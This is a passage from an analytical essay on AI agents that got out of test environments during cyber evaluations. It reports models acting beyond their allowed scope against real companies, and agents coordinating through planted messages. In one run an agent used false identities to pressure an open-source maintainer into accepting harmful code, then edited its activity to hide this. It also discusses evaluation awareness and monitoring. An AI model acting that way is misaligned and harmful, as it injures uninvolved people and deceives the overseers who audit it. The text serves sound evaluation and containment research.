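Google didn't disclose which version of Gemini was involved, so outsiders can't tell whether its behaviour in May is relevant to any model they use.

A broken boundary can also spoil the measurement. Singh and colleagues distinguish harm that spreads outside a test from damage to the evidence the test produces, and an open internet connection can cause both. If a model finds help online, its score no longer measures what it can do on its own. Six stray runs would barely affect an average over 141,006 runs, but testers would also need to know how many models used the connection without breaking into anything.

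### When a model misjudges whether it is in a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested. If the model then acts differently, test results become a less reliable guide to its behavior in use. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being assessed, but in an attack exercise it may behave worse, doing things to a simulated company that it would refuse to do to a real one.

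Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of its real work for a test.

| | Breaks rules when it assumes a test | Breaks rules when it assumes real work | Rate measured in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on its best behaviour in tests | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Model that takes liberties in tests | 10% | 1% | 8.2% | 1.5% |

The first figure in the third column is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, and the others are calculated the same way. The tests understate the first model's risk by a factor of more than three and overstate the second's by a factor of more than five. More runs would make both estimates more precise but would not correct these errors.

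In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the second kind of mistake and took real companies for part of the test. Each model's written reasoning shows what it concluded when signs appeared that its target was real.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Eventually recognized a real company in all four, but decided in two that it must be part of the exercise | Continued |
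| Mythos 5, one run | Suspected the real internet, then argued itself back to a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model, one run | Recognized late in the run that the target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. It never reconsidered, even when automated scanners began installing the package. Anthropic notes that a realistic-looking target is weak evidence either way, because good exercises include many realistic details. The prompt had also stated that there was no internet.

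Opus 4.7 and the research model both recognized a real target, but only one of them stopped, so recognition alone didn't determine what a model did next. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models responding more appropriately, but cautions that these weren't controlled comparisons. Each model had a different scenario, and two of the three appear in only one run, so differences between the scenarios could explain the whole pattern. The evidence about what the models believed also comes from their own written reasoning, which may leave things out.

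A controlled test would give the same model the same task many times and vary only the prompt's description of the surroundings. The prompt would describe a simulation in some runs and a live network in others, but the "outside company" would always be an imitation. If the model's conduct changed with the description, the testers would know that its understanding of its situation mattered on that task. Anthropic itself raises this possibility, saying that Claude might have acted differently if the prompt had disclosed the internet access. Because a model can disbelieve the prompt, the testers would also have to check what it concluded about its situation.

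Anthropic describes its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That description is fair for the long stretches when the models had good reason to trust the prompt. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after recognizing a real company. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went to less than ideal lengths to publish its package, regardless of what it believed about its surroundings.

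Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it realized the companies were real. In Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, a Google vice president says the model had assumed the sites were within the scope of its test. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google gave the stops as a reason for not announcing the incidents, saying its safety checks had worked as intended.

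Stopping is a corrective action, and a log could confirm that it happened. But Gemini was already inside three companies' systems when it stopped, so judging the stop would also require knowing what evidence it had before it entered and whether it could have asked someone. The stops in May limited the damage, but Google apparently didn't hear about the breaches until late July. A better response would have included a warning to the testers, who could then have closed the connection before the next run.

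### The UK institute's 122 runs on the live internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks.

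Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. The report attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs were of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5's runs weren't independent, so the share in which it overstepped, about a fifth, isn't a reliable estimate of how often it oversteps. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. If an early agent hadn't left those messages, the count might have been much lower. By the 3/n rule used for Utah's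 renewals, 44 runs without an incident are still consistent with an incident rate of nearly 7%, and the limit for any one model is higher because those runs are spread over five models.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

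The edited activity also shows that an audit trail can mislead. An investigator who relied on the public page as it stood afterwards would have seen a tidier version of events than what happened. AISI could compare the page with its own transcripts.

AISI noticed much sooner than the companies had. The activity began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had stopped every run within an hour, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. The monitoring existed to protect AISI's systems in general, and AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

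Some of the behaviour came from the design of the test. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models to overstep limits, as seems to have happened in OpenAI's tests. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought that models with safety training would need that instruction.

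The 122 runs are therefore good evidence that these models, without classifiers and with an open connection, can act against real people while pursuing an assigned task. AISI can't say how likely this is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and calls its findings on this mixed.

### Realism against containment

Testers have good reason to want internet access because real attackers use it, and Irregular argues that scenarios are less realistic without it. A model that looks harmless offline might be dangerous with a search engine, and a company that relied on the offline result could release it with too few safeguards. An obviously artificial environment may also make the test easier for a model to detect.

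A realistic test on the live internet exposes people who never agreed to take part. Utah's patients at least chose to use the AI, whereas the open-source maintainer did not know that he or she was part of a government evaluation. Utah's regulator also knows which company to ask when a drug renewal goes wrong, but two of Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic told them.

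Testers can give agents some network access without opening the whole internet to them. AISI's agents had internet access mainly to download tools, and a local store of approved tools would have met much of that need. Such a store needs its own checks, since OpenAI's agents used an internal software store to leave one another messages. AISI now plans network controls that permit only specific connections, and will require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Testers can also build imitation companies and people inside the environment, but they then have to show that the imitations are realistic enough for the results to apply outside the test.

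People disagree about how much improving containment can achieve. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, called concentrating only on secure test environments a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for the remaining holes if they still want to cheat. She wants research and minimum standards aimed at making models less motivated to cheat.

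Her argument fits OpenAI's case, in which agents exploited an unknown weakness to get out, better than Irregular's tests, where the connection was already open. As Irregular says, existing safeguards, properly applied, would probably have stopped most of those incidents, though it doubts this will remain true as models improve. Checking a test's connection and verifying a model's motives are both worth doing, but the first takes minutes and nobody yet knows how to do the second.

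### Staged release, monitoring and retesting

Singh and colleagues arrange testing in stages, each of which drops one simplifying assumption. Testing starts with a fixed set of questions, then moves to a simulation that responds to the system, then to the real software connected to the simulation, and finally to a supervised trial in the field. Before moving on, the testers should state which assumption the next stage will test and what will limit the damage if that assumption is false.

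For the refund agent, the shop might begin with imitation payments, move to real refunds that a person approves, and then let the agent pay refunds of up to £20 without approval, with a daily limit of £200 across all customers. Only the last stage tests how the agent behaves when nobody approves its refunds, and the daily limit caps how much the shop can lose. The earlier stages still matter because a live trial is a poor place to look for a software fault that nobody logged.

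Monitoring has to continue after release because customers and their problems change. AISI is introducing monitors that can flag or block an action during an evaluation, and the same approach could work in everyday use. The shop would define in advance what the agent should never do, such as paying an account that doesn't belong to the customer, so that the monitor could block those actions without interpreting the agent's reasons.

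An agent needs new tests when it gets a new model version, a new tool or wider permissions. If the shop lets the agent issue vouchers, the agent's clean record on refunds doesn't show how it will handle them. Some results also go out of date even when the system hasn't changed. An invented company name that was free in March can belong to somebody by June, and Irregular now proposes to recheck its scenarios before each run.

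Retesting everything after every small update would be slow, and a firm under time pressure might skip it. The shop can use the six assumptions to choose what to retest. If it changes only its payment service, it should retest how often payments time out and whether its spending limits still work, but it may be able to keep its results on how the agent reads complaints. A change of language model affects nearly everything, so the shop should then repeat every test.

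Regulators face the same difficulty when they respond to an incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin quoted by Soares, points out that a company can say it has shut down the model responsible and is using a different one. An order covering only the old model would then accomplish little. Pandit suggests that authorities might restrict models' internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. This restriction would apply to the test environment as well as the model.

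Courts may also consider how testers prepared. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Legal researcher Gianmarco Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it didn't want an incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. If they do, a dated record showing that someone tested the internet connection before the run and found it closed would be stronger evidence than a prompt telling the model it had no internet access.
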